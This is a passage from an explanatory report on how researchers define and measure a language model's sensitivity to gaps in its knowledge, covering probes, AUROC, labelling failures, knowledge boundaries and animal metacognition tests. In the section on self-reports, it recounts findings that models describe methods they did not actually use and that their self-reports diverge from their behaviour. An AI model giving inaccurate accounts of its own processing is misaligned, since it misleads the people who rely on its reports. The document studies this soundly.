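# How to Define and Measure a Machine's Sensitivity to the Limits of Its Representations

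## Four things that "knowing its limits" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a passage continues. It will usually answer a question whether or not its training gave it a reliable basis for doing so, and its wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones. A system that gave some warning in the bad cases would be more useful, and people commonly say that such a system "knows its limits". A person who knows her limits has some view of herself, but a machine might give good warnings without one. Researchers can directly measure a narrower property: whether a system's responses or internal signals differ between cases where its representation of the world fails and cases where it does not. That difference is the system's sensitivity to the limits of its representations.

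Psychologists study the human version as metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own processing, and many of the methods for studying machines come from their work. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the work on language models in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition. Some researchers use the word for a model revising its own draft, others for evaluating competence from internal representations, and others for changing strategy when the task changes. A small worked example is therefore a better starting point than the word itself.

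### Two chemists and one question

Suppose someone asks a language model for the birthplaces of two chemists. One is real but obscure, with an entry in a biographical dictionary and not much else. The other is invented, with a name that fits the same country and period. The model may or may not have learned the real chemist's birthplace in training, but any town it names for the invented one is an error, because that chemist has no birthplace.

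Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, made this comparison on a large scale, putting famous, obscure and fabricated names into the same short question. The paper distinguishes being familiar with a name from having reliable facts to go with it. A model might recognize the obscure chemist's name from its training text, for example, and still have no information about the chemist's birthplace.

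The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often a few thousand of them, called the hidden state. Each layer adds to the list it receives, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. The hidden state at the last token of the chemist's name can therefore reflect the whole name and anything the model has retrieved about it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for differences in the hidden state at this position between entities a model can recall facts about and entities it cannot.

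A representation is an internal state that encodes an input, an entity or a category, and on which a system's answers depend. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a pattern of activity is a representation only if it carries information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the system can get the property wrong. The paper drops the third requirement on the ground that misrepresentation alone explains nothing, but error is central to the subject of this report. A representation fails in a given case when, by a rule the researcher fixed in advance, it does not support correct answers or expectations. A system can still give a specific answer when its representation fails. The invented chemist's surname may suggest Sweden, and the question includes the word "chemist", which could be enough to produce a plausible Swedish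 town.

At the end of the stack the model turns its hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next. These token probabilities are the easiest signal to read. If the model has learned the real chemist's birthplace well, one town may take most of the probability, and if it has not, many towns may share it. A more pointed question gives a cleaner reading. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses prompts that end just before the word "real" or "fictional" would come, and computes

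p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

If the model gives 0.30 to "real" and 0.10 to "fictional", then p is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, which leaves out the 0.60 that went to other words. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, use the term "implicit confidence" for readings from token probabilities. Explicit confidence is what the model states in words, such as "I'm 70% sure".

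A researcher can also skip the output and read the hidden state with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the results and a learned constant b, and predicts from the total, score = w·h + b. For the chemists, the researcher would collect hidden states for several hundred names, label each one by whether the model gives the right birthplace, fit the probe on some of the names and test it on the rest.

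The usual measure for either kind of score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose the scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for three chemists whose birthplaces the model gets right, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 for three it gets wrong. The success has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Only the ranking counts, so halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged. The AUROC therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is whether answers with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

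### Tracking, use, privacy and self-representation

With these terms in hand, "the model knows its limits" comes apart into four claims of increasing strength.

In the weakest sense, a model knows its limits if some signal inside it tracks its failures. For example, the probe's score tends to be lower for chemists whose birthplaces the model gets wrong. This is useful because an engineer could attach an alarm to the signal, but it implies nothing about what the model does. The hidden state could clearly mark the invented chemist's name as unfamiliar, and the model could still name a town. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe's high accuracy shows that information is present in the hidden state, but later layers may never use it.

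A stronger claim is that the model uses the signal, so that it declines to answer, hedges or looks the chemist up *because* the signal is low. Suppose the model declines when asked about the invented chemist and gives the correct town for the real one. The signal and the refusals are correlated, but both might depend on something else, such as the oddness of the name. To show that the model uses the signal, a researcher has to change the signal without changing the question and see whether the refusals change too.

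Even a signal that the model uses may reflect only public cues, meaning information about difficulty that an outside observer could get from the input or from general knowledge. For example, if a model declines whenever a name looks rare, its refusals will track failure fairly well, since models tend to get rare names wrong, but anybody reading the question could do the same. People rely on such cues too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who report low confidence on questions that look hard, whatever they actually know. The claim of privacy is that the signal carries information about likely failure that depends on the system's own internal state and that public cues cannot supply.

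The two chemists are a poor test of privacy, because an observer with a good biographical dictionary can tell which of them existed. A better test would use two equally obscure real chemists, only one of whom had an obituary in the training text. An observer couldn't tell which one from the names, so a signal in the model that separates them would be private.

Information in a network can be private only relative to an observer with limited access, because anyone with a copy of the network can run it and read every number. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) count information as private if it goes beyond what the input alone provides. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothesis of "privileged access" with a higher bar, which requires information that an outsider could not reliably recover by analysing the model's behaviour. That behaviour could include the model's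 answers to a thousand earlier questions about chemists.

Privacy is a stronger claim about a system than use, but it doesn't imply use. A model can have a private signal in its hidden state and never act on it, and it can act on a signal that is entirely public.

The strongest claim is that the system represents the signal as being about itself. This requires a state whose content is roughly "my information about this chemist is poor", not just a state that varies with failure. Such a state is a second-order representation, meaning that its content concerns another of the system's representations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) includes a similar requirement in its definition of introspection. The model's report must derive from an internal representation of the state being reported, rather than translate that state directly into words.

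A simple rule could satisfy the other claims without seeming to satisfy this one. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state passes a threshold. The equivalent for chemists would print "I don't know this person" whenever an internal familiarity score fell below 0.3. If the score separated equally obscure chemists by what the model had learned about them, the printed sentence would track failure, depend causally on the score and contain information that no reader of the question has. But the rule only compares a number with a threshold, and although its output contains the word "I", it is hard to see what we would gain by calling it the system's view of itself. There is no agreement on what more a system would need, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

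Researchers can test the rest without settling that dispute. To test tracking, they compare readings of the signal across successes and failures. To test use, they alter the signal and see whether the answers change. To test privacy, they compare the signal with an outside predictor that has the question and the relevant general knowledge. All three tests rely on differences between measured quantities, so researchers can run them without a theory of what, if anything, those quantities mean to the system.

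### The general form of the definition

An operational definition ties a concept to a procedure for measuring it. For sensitivity to limits, the general form is this: system S is sensitive to failures F over task set T, through response B, if the probability of B differs between F and not-F with named cues held fixed. In symbols, for tasks from T given to S, and for cues C held at some value c,

P(B | F, C = c) ≠ P(B | not-F, C = c).

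The psychologist Robert Hampton's criteria for tests of animals, which cannot report what they know, have a similar structure.

Without the condition on cues, a model could seem sensitive to failures of its representation when it is only responding to how rare a name looks, as some made-up numbers show. A model is asked about 200 chemists, and by an independent check its representation fails for 100 of them. It declines to answer for 60 of the failures and 30 of the successes, which looks like sensitivity. But 80 of the failures have rare-looking names, compared with 20 of the successes. If the model declines 70% of rare-looking names and 20% of ordinary-looking ones, whether or not its representation fails, it will decline 56 + 4 = 60 failures and 14 + 16 = 30 successes, which are the totals observed.

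Choosing **S** means specifying the model's name, version, instructions, sampling settings and any tools. Ferrando and colleagues distinguish a base model from its chat version, since developers train the chat version to decline some questions when it lacks the information. These count as two systems. A model on its own and the same model with a search engine also count as two, because the model with search might find the chemist's birthplace on a web page while its hidden state for the name remains as poor as before.

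To define **F**, the researcher chooses a rule that sorts cases into failures and non-failures, and accepts whatever mistakes the rule makes. Ferrando and colleagues call an entity known if the model gets at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it gets all of them wrong, and they discard the rest. They acknowledge that a lucky guess or a lapse of recall can put an entity in the wrong group. A worse problem arises if the rule for F uses B. Suppose B is declining to answer, and the researcher counts every refusal as a failure because the model did not produce the birthplace. Refusals will then correlate with failures by definition, so the correlation is not evidence that the model is sensitive to its limits. Park and colleagues avoid this by asking the factual question and the question about knowledge in separate contexts.

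**T** fixes the questions, their wording and their mix of subjects, so a result about the birthplaces of chemists can't be assumed to hold for melting points. T also determines which cues happen to accompany failure. For example, if all the well-documented chemists in T were German and all the obscure ones Portuguese, nationality alone would predict success.

**B** may be a refusal, a stated confidence, a token probability above some threshold or a probe score, and the choice determines which claim a result can support. A difference in refusals is evidence about the model's behaviour, but showing that a particular signal causes the refusals requires an intervention. A difference in probe scores supports only a claim about tracking, and it depends partly on the labels the researcher chose and the weights the researcher fitted. These measures are not interchangeable, because a model's token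 probabilities might separate good answers from bad ones even if it always says it is "certain".

Finally, holding cues fixed rules out only the cues that someone thought to list. Brzezinka made the fabricated names well formed in Polish and roughly as long as the famous ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* pairs each fictional entity, such as a river or a mineral, with a real one of the same type. Any cue left off the list may still explain the difference, so a claim of privacy is provisional in a way that a claim of tracking is not.

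The inequality also doesn't specify how large the difference must be. Given enough questions to rule out chance, a model that declined 31% of failures and 30% of successes would satisfy it, but would be nearly useless as a source of warnings.

Changing S, F, T or B changes the probabilities being compared, so a result applies to the combination the researcher chose, and extending it to others takes more evidence. The chosen combination may also not capture what people wanted to know when they asked about limits. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats this as a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A chat model's refusals could satisfy the definition for chemists' birthplaces but not for their dates of birth. Both results would be correct, but neither would justify saying without qualification that the model knows its limits.

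## Deciding what counts as a failure of the representation

The simplest rule for F is to count every wrong answer as a failure, but a model may answer wrongly despite holding the right information, or guess correctly without it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for facts that models hold but cannot produce on request, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a model as *encoding* a fact if it could supply the missing name after reading the original passage up to that point, and as *knowing* the fact only if it could answer four separate questions, two of which reversed the direction of the source. For example, a model might complete a passage about Oasis with the name of the club where the band first played, but fail to say which band first played at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models when the study appeared,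 encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without intermediate reasoning, failed to recall between a quarter and a third. The passages may sometimes have helped a model guess, but the smallest model failed to encode 85% of the facts, so the passages can't often have given the answer away.

Correct guesses are harder to spot because nothing looks wrong. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have recalled the fact or relied on the Swedish-sounding name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) re-examined 1,209 items that earlier researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because the model completed them correctly. They judged that 510 probably depended on such shortcuts and, using another check based on Wikipedia page views, that 365 were unlikely to have been memorized.

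### What makes a concept unreliable

These errors and successes all concern single facts. A representation can also stand for a whole category, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea's *Concept-metacognition* (2019) describes how such representations go wrong in people. Shea treats a concept as a mental representation that a thinker uses to categorise things, to reason and to carry forward what she has learned. For example, after cracking one hazelnut, she expects the next to rattle and taste the same way. Her concept is reliable to the extent that it produces many and varied correct expectations. Shea suggests estimating this reliability by sampling the expectations she forms when she applies the concept and counting how many more are correct than incorrect.

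Those expectations can fail because she has encoded little about the category. A non-specialist may know little about the Higgs boson except that physicists first detected it at the Large Hadron Collider. Her expectations can also fail because she miscategorises something, for instance by taking an acorn for a hazelnut. If her representation did not distinguish the two at all, she could not detect the mistake from it. Finally, the category may be a poor basis for expectations. Learning that someone is a motorist tells you less about their other characteristics than learning that they are a priest. This need not be due to ignorance, since there may be less to learn about motorists.

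Language models have rough equivalents. A model may have learned almost nothing about an obscure chemist, or it may confuse two chemists who share a surname. A model that infers birthplaces from surnames is relying on a weak category. It could have learned everything about Swedish surnames and still be wrong about a chemist with a Swedish surname who was born in Minnesota.

Shea distinguishes confidence in a single categorisation from an assessment of the concept used to make it. In an experiment he describes, people learned six bird families from pictures and then predicted, for each family, how accurately they would classify new birds. These predictions, which psychologists call category learning judgements, are assessments of the concept. They can differ from confidence about a particular bird, because someone who is generally bad at identifying orioles may be rightly sure about a typical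 one. People's category learning judgements are roughly accurate, though repetition alone can shift them. Shea also allows that an assessment of a concept might be only a feeling, which the thinker could have without any concept of a concept.

Most machine studies measure errors on single items and confidence in single answers. The rule that Ferrando and colleagues used goes a little further because it checks several attributes of the same entity, and so samples how much the model has encoded about it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tests categorisation more directly. It had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then asked them in a separate query whether their own output qualified. Every model was inconsistent to some degree, with incoherence scores from 0.02 to 0.64, all better than random. These scores are evidence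 of how reliably models use a concept, but not of whether they give any warning when the concept is unreliable. A machine version of the bird experiment could show a model labelled examples of several invented minerals, have it predict its accuracy on twenty new specimens of each, and then test it on them.

### Four ways to label failures

For single items, the method that takes the least work is to compare one answer per question with a reference answer. This shows whether that answer is wrong, which is usually what a user wants to know. But using the result to label the representation counts lapses of recall as missing information and lucky guesses as knowledge.

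The failure labels also contain the grader's mistakes. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares two ways of grading the same answers. One counts an answer as correct if enough of its words overlap with the reference, and the other uses a second language model as a judge. A common error detector scores answers by perplexity, which is higher when the model gave its own words lower probability. For Mistral 7B on a set of real search queries, this detector's AUROC was 0.852 under word overlap and 0.584 under the judge, although only the failure labels had changed. For a Llama model on trivia questions, switching to the judge raised the detector's AUROC from 0.733 to 0.789. The judge is the better grader, since it agreed far more closely with human annotators on a sample of 200 answers.

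That study counted responses the judge labelled "refuse" as errors, which is the circular labelling described earlier if refusal is the response being studied. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) does the opposite for questions about non-existent entities. Annotators gave a response 1 if the model said it knew nothing about the entity and 0 if it made something up. This is a sensible way to grade behaviour, but it cannot show where the representation failed, because the model had nothing to recall in either case.

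Another method, which takes more computation, is to ask each question several times, or in several wordings, and label a failure only if the model keeps getting it wrong. This removes much of the effect of luck but not of shortcuts, because a model can use a shortcut consistently. Saynova and colleagues had GPT-2 XL complete sentences about people with computer-generated names, about whom it could have memorized nothing. They collected more than 8,000 completions that ranked among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. If the same kind of shortcut happens to give the right answer about a real person, this method will count the model's guess as knowledge.

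Repetition can also miss knowledge that a model has but doesn't produce. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a fact as the fraction of all pairs of a correct and a plausible incorrect answer in which the correct answer gets the higher score. One of the scores it tests comes from a probe on the model's hidden states. The study sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the true answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer the model had produced. The repetition rule would count these questions among the clearest failures of the representation.

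Questions about invented entities, like the made-up chemist, rule out lucky guesses. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixes 240 questions that have no supported answer with 960 ordinary ones. Some of the 240 are about made-up works or events, such as a mural in a fictional civic hall, and others join plausible elements into a relation that no source supports. The rest leave out information that anyone would need, as in a question about which of two identical folders somebody moved. This last group shows a limit of the method, because even a person with perfect knowledge of the world would decline those questions. Declining them therefore reflects careful reading more than any gap in a representation.

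The larger problem is that invented questions tend to be recognizable from their wording. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words and letter sequences of a small development set, and it separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.98. A model that declines the unanswerable questions may be responding to the same patterns. It is also impossible to prove that an invented name is absent from all training data. Reviewers searched public indexes for each question and found no supported answer, which makes an accidental match unlikely but doesn't rule one out.

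The last method is to withhold information from training, as a researcher could do with one chemist's obituary if she trained the model herself. This gives the best control over why the model lacks a fact, but the model may still be able to infer what was withheld. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason before answering could recover up to a fifth of the facts they had failed to encode, perhaps by inferring them from related ones. The opposite mistake, assuming that a model learned everything in its training text, would be worse for small models. The small model that failed to encode 85% of the facts had very probably been trained on Wikipedia.

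For most commercial models, outsiders can't check what the training text contained, and proxies are weak. Meng and colleagues labeled ordinary questions by how likely they were to have appeared in training data. When they strictly matched the likely questions to the unlikely ones by type and subject, only ten remained in each group.

### Separating knowledge from certainty

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) combined repetition with a change of prompt to separate errors a model makes because it lacks the knowledge from errors it makes despite having it, and then to see how certain the model was in the second case. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two large sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

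After showing each model three worked examples, the researchers collected six answers to each question: the model's most likely answer and five random samples. They classed a question as known if all six answers were correct and as unknown if none were. By this rule, about 66% of TriviaQA and 31% to 35% of Natural Questions counted as known. The researchers set aside the 3% to 6% of questions that had a mix of correct and incorrect answers. They drew the random samples at a fairly low temperature, which favours likely answers, so more varied samples might have made this mixed group larger.

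Next they asked the known questions again under different prompts. Some included an instruction to be accurate, some used the voice of a hesitant user, one described a student who only needed to pass a test, and others imitated ordinary requests. The models now got between 4% and 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama 3.1 had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" it named the Arctic fox.

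Simhi and colleagues checked the labels with steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity while it runs, in this case the difference between the average activity for correct answers and the average for errors. If steering adds no facts, it should help mainly when the model already has the fact. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors labelled as made despite knowledge, and 5% to 7% of those labelled as made without it. This gap is good evidence that the two groups differ, but weaker evidence about any single question, because most errors in both groups stayed wrong. The researchers also fitted a separate direction for each group, so part of the gap may come from the directions rather than from what the model had stored.

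They then measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that token and the runner-up, and semantic entropy, which is higher when sampled answers spread across more meanings. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated errors from correct answers, using equal numbers of each. Depending on the model, the questions and the measure, 9% to 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were above the certainty threshold, and so looked like successful recall from the output alone. These errors also recurred across prompts more often than random sets of errors did, so they are unlikely to be noise around the threshold.

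A model can therefore be certain or uncertain whether or not it has the fact, so we can't tell from its confidence score which errors come from missing information. The definition of F determines how a sensitivity measure scores a confident error about a fact the model has. The model's confidence counts as a missed failure if F means "the answer is wrong", but as a correct reading if F means "the information is missing", because the model has the information.

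### Ten questions under two rules

The definition of failure can matter a lot. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the birthplaces of ten real chemists and records its confidence in each answer. She then asks each question in five other wordings, for six answers per chemist. Under the *single-answer rule*, the representation fails if the first answer is wrong. Under the *six-wording rule*, it fails if fewer than three of the six answers are right.

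| Chemist | Confidence | First answer | Right answers out of six | Single-answer rule | Six-wording rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 6 | no failure | no failure |
| 2 | 0.90 | wrong | 5 | **failure** | no failure |
| 3 | 0.85 | right | 6 | no failure | no failure |
| 4 | 0.80 | right | 5 | no failure | no failure |
| 5 | 0.75 | wrong | 4 | **failure** | no failure |
| 6 | 0.60 | wrong | 0 | **failure** | **failure** |
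| 7 | 0.50 | right | 4 | no failure | no failure |
| 8 | 0.40 | right | 1 | no failure | **failure** |
| 9 | 0.30 | wrong | 0 | **failure** | **failure** |
| 10 | 0.20 | wrong | 1 | **failure** | **failure** |

The rules disagree about chemists 2 and 5, whose birthplaces the model usually gets right but got wrong in the single answer, and about chemist 8, whose birthplace it got right by luck. Under the single-answer rule, five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.68. Under the six-wording rule, there are six non-failures and four failures. The non-failure has the higher confidence in 23 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.96.

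The difference is greater when the model acts on its confidence. Suppose the researcher has it hand over every question on which its confidence is below 0.55, which means the questions about chemists 7 to 10. Under the single-answer rule, these four questions include two of the five failures and two of the five successes, or 40% of each, so handing over questions shows no sensitivity. Under the six-wording rule, they include three of the four failures (75%) and one of the six non-failures (17%).

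The right rule depends on how the score will be used. Somebody about to rely on an answer needs the single-answer rule, and would be misled by the 0.96 because it counts the confident errors about chemists 2 and 5 in the model's favour. A developer deciding which facts to add to the training text would learn more from the six-wording rule. The researcher has to choose the rule before she sees the scores, so that she doesn't compute both and report the better one as the model's sensitivity.

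She should also be careful about replacing the six wordings with six samples of one wording, because the model's token probabilities would then determine both its confidence and how often its answers agree. The label would no longer be fully independent of the signal.

### Why the knowledge boundary moves

Researchers often describe the line between what a model knows and what it doesn't as its knowledge boundary. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, give a formal definition. Take a fact k, the set Q of all questions that express it, and a threshold ε above one half. The fact is inside the boundary if

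P(correct answer | q) > ε for at least one q in Q.

If a model gets a fact right in every wording, the knowledge is prompt-agnostic. If it gets the fact right in only some wordings, the knowledge is prompt-sensitive, and if it gets the fact right in none, that fact is outside the boundary. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) uses "outward" boundary for facts that a model gets right in all the available wordings, and "parametric" boundary for those it gets right in at least one. Calderon and colleagues' distinction between knowing and encoding has the same form.

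Nobody can try every wording, so any measured boundary depends on which ones the researcher tried. With one randomly chosen wording per fact, Yin and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B answered 34% of one set of facts correctly. The figure rose to 55% when they accepted a correct answer to any of the listed paraphrases, and to 71% when they used an algorithm that adjusts the wording to make the right answer more likely while keeping the meaning close to the original. The measured failure rate therefore fell from 66% to 29% with no change to the model. Because the algorithm could leak the answer into the question, they also ran it on false facts. It produced the false answer in 3.4% of cases, compared with 1.3% for a single ordinary wording, which suggests that leakage explains little of the increase in correct answers.

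Wording may matter less on average than these figures suggest, at least for newer models. Calderon and colleagues compared phrasings close to the source with more natural ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. But they compared overall distributions, so a model could still have recalled some individual facts under only one of the phrasings. The direction of the question had a clearer effect. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it encoded when the question ran in the same direction as the source and 74% when it ran in reverse. The disadvantage disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice, and most of the models did slightly better on the reversed ones. Whether a fact falls inside the boundary can therefore depend on whether the model has to produce the answer or only recognize it.

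Changing the instructions can move the apparent boundary without changing what the model can recall. Meng and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B declined only 11% of the unanswerable questions under their standard prompt, but 73% under a more compact version of the same instructions. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 41% to 37%. The change is mostly in B, the model's readiness to decline, so a researcher who inferred the boundary from refusals would wrongly conclude that the model knew much less under the compact prompt.

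The boundary also depends on what the task requires the model to do with a fact. A model could reliably name a vulnerability but be unreliable at designing a system that avoids it. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on tasks that ranged from recalling facts to designing secure systems, and placed each model's boundary at the most demanding level where it was still reliable. All five did well at recalling facts and identifying known vulnerabilities, but much worse at evaluating and creating designs.

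## Testing behaviour without asking for a self-report

Asking a model whether it has a poor representation of a chemist may not reveal whether it does. The model learned to write from human text, which is full of people saying that they are certain, that a name sounds familiar or that they have no idea, so it can produce a similar sentence to suit the question, regardless of what it has learned about the chemist. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids self-reports for this reason and tests models through games. An article in YFile (2023), the news site of York University in Canada, describes the same difficulty in tests for sentience and calls it the "gaming problem". A system trained on human text can reproduce the behaviour that persuades people, even if nobody intends to deceive them.

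Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. But when someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the school method of adding the columns and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing it.

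Developers also train chat models to present themselves in a certain way. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* gave models a questionnaire about traits drawn from how language models behave rather than from human psychology. The 2026 study found that the models' answers were consistent and repeatable but barely tracked human ratings of their behaviour. For one trait close to helpfulness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people, so a researcher who used models as judges would have wrongly concluded that the self-reports were accurate. The questions were about character, so the results are only indirect evidence about how well models report gaps in their knowledge.

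Self-reports do carry some information on that narrower subject. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), most models were right more often when they reported higher confidence, whether they reported it before or after solving the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested overestimated its chances of success, but most predicted their successes better than chance.

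This accuracy may come only from public cues, such as how hard a question looks. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) found that a model's yes-or-no self-assessments described another model's performance about as well as its own. Ackerman compared stated confidence with choices in a game where models could hand questions to a teammate. In most comparisons, stated confidence depended more on visible signs of difficulty than the choices did, and less on how uncertain the model had been when it answered. Choices are therefore better evidence than statements, but only somewhat, because visible difficulty affects both.

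### Hampton's criteria and the dolphin

People who study animals have never had the option of asking. Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, sets four criteria for a laboratory test of metacognition:

1. There is a primary behaviour that the researcher can observe and score for accuracy or efficiency, such as answering a question.
2. Performance on it varies, so that there are successes and failures to compare.
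3. There is a secondary behaviour, also observable, from which the researcher can infer monitoring or control, such as skipping a question.
4. The researcher explicitly tests whether the two behaviours are correlated.

In the terms used so far, the primary behaviour supplies the failures F and the secondary behaviour is the response B. Hampton adds that the correlation is most convincing when the researcher controls what the subject knows, for instance by never showing it some of the material. The criteria don't specify how the subject produces the correlation, so a subject that meets them has metacognition in Hampton's broad sense even if the mechanism is very simple.

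In 1995, J. David Smith and colleagues carried out the first published study of metacognition in an animal, a bottlenose dolphin. The dolphin learned to press a left paddle when it heard a tone of 2,100 Hz and a right paddle for any lower tone, from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. It made more mistakes as the lower tones approached 2,100 Hz. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with an easy one, a 1,200 Hz tone. The dolphin rarely pressed this paddle after low tones, but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz.

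This meets all four criteria, but Hampton lists four mechanisms that could each have produced the result, so it may not show that the dolphin knew when it was unsure.

| Mechanism | How it could explain the dolphin's choices | Control that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental cue | Tones just below 2,100 Hz had seldom led to a reward, so the dolphin learned to press the third paddle for those tones | Change the stimuli, for example to 3,100 Hz against 2,200–3,099 Hz, and see whether the pattern carries over immediately |
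| The subject's own behaviour as a cue | The dolphin wavered on hard trials and learned to press the third paddle when it was wavering | Offer the chance to decline before the test appears |
| Response competition | On hard trials the dolphin had only a weak tendency to press left or right, so the third paddle won by default | Offer the chance to decline before or after the test, but not during it |
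| Introspection | The dolphin detected its own uncertainty and acted on it | None; researchers can only infer introspection by excluding the rest |

The original experiment had none of these controls, so all four mechanisms remain possible.

The timing of a bet affects which explanations it can rule out. In a later experiment, monkeys bet tokens on an answer after giving it but before learning whether it was right. They bet more after correct answers, and response competition can't explain this because they had already answered. But the monkeys had also taken longer to give wrong answers, and they could have learned to bet low after a slow response. Having them bet before the test would have removed that cue.

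In Hampton's own 2001 experiment, the choice came before the test. Monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then chose between a memory test that could earn a favoured reward and a less attractive reward that was guaranteed. They were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they had to take. The pictures changed daily, so the choices are hard to explain as responses to particular images. On trials with no picture to remember, the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. Hampton considers introspection the most likely explanation, but only tentatively, because he reached it by ruling out alternatives and may not have considered them all.

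Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own cognitive processes, while the evidence on capuchin monkeys remains unclear. They also describe another control for response competition. If an animal looks for more information only because no answer attracts it strongly enough, a better reward should make it answer sooner and look less, but apes and macaques did not do this. Subias and colleagues object to treating every use of an external cue as a failure of metacognition, because people may rely on such cues when they judge their own knowledge.

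The same alternatives apply to language models, with some changes. The environmental cues are features of the question, such as a rare name, a request for an exact date, or a long chemical formula. A model that writes out its reasoning also creates behavioural cues, because any false starts become part of the text it continues from. Moran and Whiting found that models trained to reason would try to solve a mathematics problem when asked only whether they could.

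A small change to a model's written reasoning can have a large effect on how often it delegates a question to a tool. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence into the reasoning of models that had this option. Even a neutral sentence, which expressed neither confidence nor doubt, changed the delegation rate by at least 3 percentage points in four of 18 experiments. In one of those four, the rate fell by 31.4 points.

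Response competition has an almost literal counterpart in a model that can reply with A, B, C, D or a letter that means "delegate", because the five letters share one total of probability. When no answer gets much of it, "delegate" may be the most probable reply even if nothing in the model has assessed the answers.

### The Delegate Game

Ackerman designed the Delegate Game with the animal experiments in mind. The study covered 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025.

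Each model first took a baseline test to show which questions it gets right when it has to answer all of them. The test used GPQA, a set of 447 difficult science questions, and 500 short factual questions selected at random from SimpleQA. Ackerman prepared both in multiple-choice and short-answer form, which made four question sets.

In the game, the prompt began with a record of 50 other questions from the same set. The record included the model's answers, usually without marking them right or wrong, and showed which questions a teammate had got right. The teammate was simulated, so Ackerman could set its accuracy. The model then saw a new question and could answer it or delegate it to the teammate. Its aim was to get the team as many right answers as possible. It never had to state its confidence. If it had a usable signal of its own likely failure, it should have delegated more of the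 questions it got wrong at baseline.

The teammate is meant to make imitation harder. Human text has many examples of people responding to difficult questions, but few of people weighing a question's difficulty against the score of a partner who has just got 40%. Ackerman also tried a simpler game in which the model could either pass or answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong. In that game, the model's choices depended more on how hard a question would seem to people in general.

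A model with a teammate can still delegate whatever looks hard. Ackerman's controls for this included the question's subject, answer type, length and share of non-letter characters. The science questions also came with human difficulty ratings. When a model's token probabilities were available, he added the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would answer correctly.

He then calculated a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two things after removing what a third can predict about each. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. For x and y with one control z, the formula is

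r(x,y | z) = [r(x,y) − r(x,z) · r(y,z)] / √[(1 − r(x,z)²)(1 − r(y,z)²)].

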